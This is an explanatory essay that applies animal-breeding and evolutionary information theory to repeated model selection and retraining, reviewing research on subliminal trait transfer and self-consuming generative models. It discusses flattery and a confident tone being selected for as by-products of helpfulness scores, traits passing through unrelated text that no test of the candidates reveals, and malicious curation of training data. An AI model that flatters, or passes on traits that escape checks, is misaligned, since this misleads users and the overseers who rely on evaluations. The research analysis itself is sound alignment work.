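Animal breeders predict how much a herd will improve per generation from how strongly they select, how accurately they judge the animals and how much the animals differ genetically. Adapted to models, their equation is

change per round = inheritance × r × σ × m(N) − harmful drift,

where r × σ × m(N) is the expected gain from a single choice and inheritance runs from 0 to 1. With full inheritance, eight candidates and r = 0.5, selection offsets drift of up to 0.71σ a round. If drift is 0.5σ, the average candidate still improves by 0.21σ a round. If drift is 1σ, the average candidate gets worse by 0.29σ a round, even though the developer picks the best-looking model every time.

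Selection can correct drift even when every candidate has drifted in the same direction, as long as the candidates still differ and the chosen model's advantage carries over to the next round through the training data. If it doesn't carry over, the developer can only reject the worst candidates the training recipe produces.

Partial inheritance is harder to model. In the breeder's equation, the next pool inherits only part of the newest gain but keeps all earlier gains. That is reasonable for a herd, whose genes carry the earlier gains. But if a developer trains a new base model from scratch on the last winner's outputs, the new model may inherit only part of the winner's whole advantage, including the earlier gains. The table shows how far the tenth release is above the first pool's average in each case, with eight candidates, r = 0.5 and no drift.

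| Inheritance | Earlier gains stay | All gains fade each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7σ | 0.7σ |
| 50% | 3.9σ | 1.4σ |
| 90% | 6.5σ | 4.6σ |
| 100% | 7.1σ | 7.1σ |

When all gains fade, 50% inheritance only doubles what a developer gets by starting afresh, and further rounds add almost nothing.

The equation also holds only if judge accuracy and drift stay constant, candidates are independent, and σ doesn't shrink. The last condition is probably the least likely to hold. If σ fell by 20% a round, the total gain from selection could never exceed 3.6 times the initial σ. With a constant drift of 0.2 times the initial σ per round, drift would exceed the gain from selection from the seventh round on.

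Judges could also become less accurate, through the extremal Goodhart effect, once the models are several standard deviations outside the range the test was designed for.

Different errors in the score also have different long-run effects. If a candidate won because it got easy questions, its successors don't inherit that luck. But if it won because the judge mistook a confident tone for honesty, its successors can learn that tone from the data it generates. Using the same judge in every round then makes the models sound steadily more confident, while the luck in each round's scores averages out.

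### Traits that nobody selects

If an unmeasured trait drifts each round by an independent random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the variances add. After ten rounds, the total drift has a standard deviation of √10 × σ, or about 3.2σ. The chance that the trait has moved by more than 3σ is then about one in three, compared with 0.3% after a single round.

Choosing a model can itself cause this drift. When a trait is unrelated to the score, the chosen model's value for that trait is a random draw from the pool. With full inheritance, that value becomes the next pool's average. Biologists see the same effect when a few individuals found a new population. A developer who starts afresh each round avoids this drift, because the spread of an unmeasured trait then stays at σ in every release.

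Training each round on the outputs of several candidates instead of one reduces the spread of unmeasured traits, but it also reduces the gain on the measured trait. If a developer used the top four candidates out of eight, and their traits averaged together, the spread of an unmeasured trait after ten rounds would fall from 3.2σ to 1.6σ, and the gain on the measured trait would fall from 7.1σ to 3.6σ.

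Traits correlated with the measured one move in a consistent direction each round. In the earlier example, where helpfulness and flattery correlate at 0.6, choosing the most helpful-looking of eight candidates raises flattery by 0.43σ a round when r is 0.5. That is less than the random variation in one round, but it adds up to 4.3σ after ten rounds, more than the 3.2σ spread from random drift. Breeders see the same effect in chickens, where selecting for fast growth also tends to produce leg and heart trouble.

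### How much passes through a model's outputs

Copying a model's weights copies all its traits, though later training can change them. How much a successor inherits is less obvious when it learns only from text the chosen model wrote. If that model's answers contain flattery, a successor can learn to imitate it, but a developer can look for the flattery and remove it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that traits can also pass through text unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning.

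Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the design. The researchers

- tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats,
- have it continue lists of three-digit numbers,
- discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators,
- fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest, without mentioning cats, and
- ask the student for its favourite animal.

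Student models sometimes acquire the teacher's preference. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, the share of the student's answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% after training on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher that preferred wolves.

That result depended heavily on the set-up. The student had the same system prompt in training and testing. When the test used a different system prompt, the share was 19.9%, and with no system prompt it was 12.9%. The researchers had also trained a small adapter rather than the whole model. The effect was weak when the adapter was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable channel.

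Later experiments suggest subliminal learning is less fragile than that. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a trait can transfer even when all the student's weights are trained, if researchers induce the trait in the teacher by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) agree that training all the weights usually prevents the effect, but they found that penalties that keep the student close to its starting point can bring it back, and that more training data strengthens it. Developers use both penalties and large datasets, so the effect's absence from one small experiment with full training isn't very reassuring.

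### Does the successor need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues theorized that when teacher and student have the same starting weights, under certain conditions a training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. They found no transfer between models with independent starting weights.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism that fits this. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity mostly in one direction, and the student learns a similar shift because it helps predict the teacher's numbers. Another model represents cats differently, so the shift does less to help it predict the numbers. When the researchers added an OLMo model's own trait directions to its activity, it became worse at predicting numbers written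 by a Qwen model with the same traits.

A shared base now seems helpful but not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small Pythia models on number sequences. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their pre-training data in a different order, 19% of students did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points. A few increases were far larger, up to 61 points, but the strongest transfers between different models often followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

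This suggests that a developer who replaced the base model between rounds would remove most of the hidden inheritance through sampled text. Replacing it may not help when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Many developers train smaller models this way because the probabilities carry far more information than the text alone. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with this method, students that shared the teacher's base model did not consistently inherit more than other students, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

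Models that behave alike can also differ in how much of a trait they pass on. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models to favor bears, using documents that stated the preference at either the start or the end. The two groups of teachers were about equally biased, but those trained on documents with the preference at the start passed on much less of the bias. If the same holds for sycophancy, two candidates with equal scores could produce successors that flatter to very different degrees, and no test of the candidates themselves would reveal the difference.

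The student may also acquire a related trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, cities and animals, then measured how each student's preferences changed across all 30 options in the category. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), the student's preference for some other option rose more than its preference for the one the teacher preferred.

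The teacher's own trait came first against 29 competitors in about a quarter of cases. An option chosen at random would come first only about 3% of the time, so the trait clearly did pass on, along with related traits.

These experiments mostly concern favourite animals in small models, and they are deliberately hard cases because the training text never mentions the trait. Ordinary training answers openly show a model's manners and opinions, so they should usually pass traits on more strongly. Filtering the text can't guarantee that a trait won't be passed on. In the Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained when the number lists matched only how often the teacher used each number and were otherwise in random order.

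### Retraining on chosen outputs

A developer can also choose among a model's outputs, rather than among models, and train the next model on the outputs people preferred. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed repeated rounds of this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their example is the image generator Midjourney, which shows a user four pictures and enlarges the one the user picks. Later models can train on a public dataset of these enlarged pictures.

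In their model, the user sees K outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is the reward, or how much people like output x. (This r is unrelated to judge accuracy.) The next model learns the distribution of picked outputs perfectly. Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round then raises the average of e^r by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^r*,

where r* is the highest reward that the original model can reach. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance, as the gain from selection among candidates is proportional to their spread. But here the variance shrinks to zero as the rounds continue. The reward approaches its maximum, and the model ends up producing only the best-liked outputs in its original range.

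When K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of every output by e^r(x) and rescales. Suppose a model gives blunt and gentle answers equally often, and a mild majority preference for gentle answers makes their reward higher by 1. The odds of a gentle answer grow by a factor of 2.7 each round, so after five rounds 99.3% of answers are gentle, even though a minority of people wanted blunt ones.

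Ferbach and colleagues tried the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 that a simulated user had picked. When the reward was how much an image looked like an aeroplane, the model produced almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. Another reward was a classifier's confidence about the image, whatever its class. Nobody had chosen to favour particular classes, but their proportions still became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some of them.

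Mixing in real photographs kept the classes roughly equal, while the average reward still rose at first and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can move from the real data when chosen outputs make up less than 1/K of the training mixture, where K is the number of options in each choice. With four options, chosen outputs must make up less than a quarter of the mixture, and if they make up a tenth, the KL divergence from the real data can't exceed 0.41 nats. Adding more real data increases stability but weakens optimisation towards the preferences, whether they are good or bad.

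Two later papers relax the assumption that everyone chooses honestly by a fixed standard. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data doesn't protect the model when some of the choices are malicious. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), people's preferences change in response to the model's output, which alters where the process settles. Preferences may drift and diversity may collapse. Changing preferences also matter for the breeder's equation, because judges who have grown used to flattering models could score flattery well and see no decline.

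### Choosing outputs and choosing models

The loss of diversity in Ferbach and colleagues' theorem comes from choosing among individual outputs. A developer who instead picks one of eight candidate models, and trains the next model on an unfiltered sample of its answers, does not filter out the less popular answers. The developer does lose the variety between models, because the other seven candidates have no successors. Training the next eight candidates with different data or seeds can restore some of that variety.

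Under the breeder's equation, a trait needs this new variation to move 7.1σ beyond the first pool's average. The theorem assumes no new variation, so the model's outputs can never be better than the best it could already produce.

Choosing outputs conveys much more information than choosing a model. Picking one picture from four carries up to two bits, so 2,500 picks carry up to 5,000, while a choice among eight models carries up to three. Outputs are also easier to separate than traits. A developer can keep a model's honest answers about its mistakes and drop its flattering answers about poetry, but a developer who chooses the model itself has to accept both. However, picking outputs changes the next model's weights, so it is a form of training and can pass on more of a judge's errors than choosing among models can.

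### Information gained over many rounds

Choosing among eight candidates conveys at most 3 bits, so ten such choices convey at most 30. The tenth model could reflect all 30 if each chosen model supplies the next round's training data, but at most 3 if each release starts afresh. In the earlier calculation, describing 50 independent values to within 10% of their original variance took 83 bits, which would require at least 28 rounds.

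Since Kimura's *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), biologists have asked how quickly selection can build up information. Kimura measured genetic information by how unlikely an organism's genes would be to arise by chance. He showed that it accumulates in proportion to the fitness a population loses while better genes replace worse ones, and estimated a gain of about 10^8 bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began, or about one bit every five years.

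The blog post *Selection As Noisy Channel* explains how much growth a population loses when one gene variant replaces another, which J. B. S. Haldane worked out in 1957. As a variant spreads from an initial frequency p to the whole population, the total loss is −ln p nats. This total doesn't depend on the strength of selection, because stronger selection loses more growth per generation but finishes sooner. For a variant that one in eight individuals carries at the start, the loss is 2.1 nats, or three bits, the same as the information in a choice among eight candidates.

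Robert Worden later argued for a strict speed limit on evolution. David MacKay replied that sex makes the limit much looser, since recombination lets offspring combine good genes from different parents. In his model, a population without recombination gains about one bit per generation, while one with recombination can gain on the order of √G bits for a genome of size G. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains that shuffling G genes leaves individuals differing by roughly √G in how many good ones they carry, so removing the worse half improves the average by about that much at once. For a million genes, that would be about 1,000 bits. Worden objected that MacKay's result needs every gene to contribute to fitness separately, which he considers unrealistic.

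Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. The information a population gains per generation can't exceed its size times a measure of how much fitness varies within it (or twice that, if selection acts on both parents). Populations get closest to this limit under weak selection, where a population of N can gain up to N bits per unit of fitness variation, compared with only one bit per unit when selection is strong enough to leave a single parent.

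Choosing one model from eight is this extreme case. The winner has eight times the average number of successors, which gives a fitness variation of log2 8, or three bits. The limit is therefore 8 × 3 = 24 bits, but the choice yields only three. Hledík and colleagues also note that artificial selection beyond a certain strength increases the immediate response but reduces the long-term response, because it uses up diversity. A developer planning many rounds might therefore do better to keep several lineages than one winner, though this would cost more because developers pay for every candidate they train.

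### Where the comparison with evolution fails

Some of the selection in a population must go toward preserving genes that already work, because mutations keep damaging them. In one of Hledík and colleagues' simulations, weak selection on 1,000 genes in a population of 40 maintained about 88 bits of information against mutation. Model weights copy without error, so a model needs this kind of selection only when further training causes drift. A developer can reduce the amount needed by retraining less often.

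Developers can get some of the benefits of sexual reproduction by combining candidate models. Averaging the weights of two checkpoints, as the *Olmo 3* developers did, blends them and may dilute what was best in each. Training the next model on one candidate's answers about its own mistakes and another's answers to grieving users is closer to genetic recombination, because each candidate contributes what it does well. No experiment described here tests whether values combine this way.

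Mutations also arise regardless of what would help the organism, while developers change a training recipe because they have some idea of what went wrong. Gradient descent adjusts all of a model's weights in response to each batch of examples, whereas natural selection can't favor a useful variant until one appears. The biological limits therefore apply to choosing among candidates but not to the training that produces them.

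Choosing a checkpoint is more like breeding than natural selection. Breeders also choose by what they can measure and get the correlated traits as well, whereas natural selection acts on reproduction itself, with no proxy score. Breeders can rarely go back to an earlier generation, but a developer who has saved the old weights can reload them in a day. Doing so gives up every gain made since, which is why OpenAI didn't go back further when it withdrew its April 2025 update.
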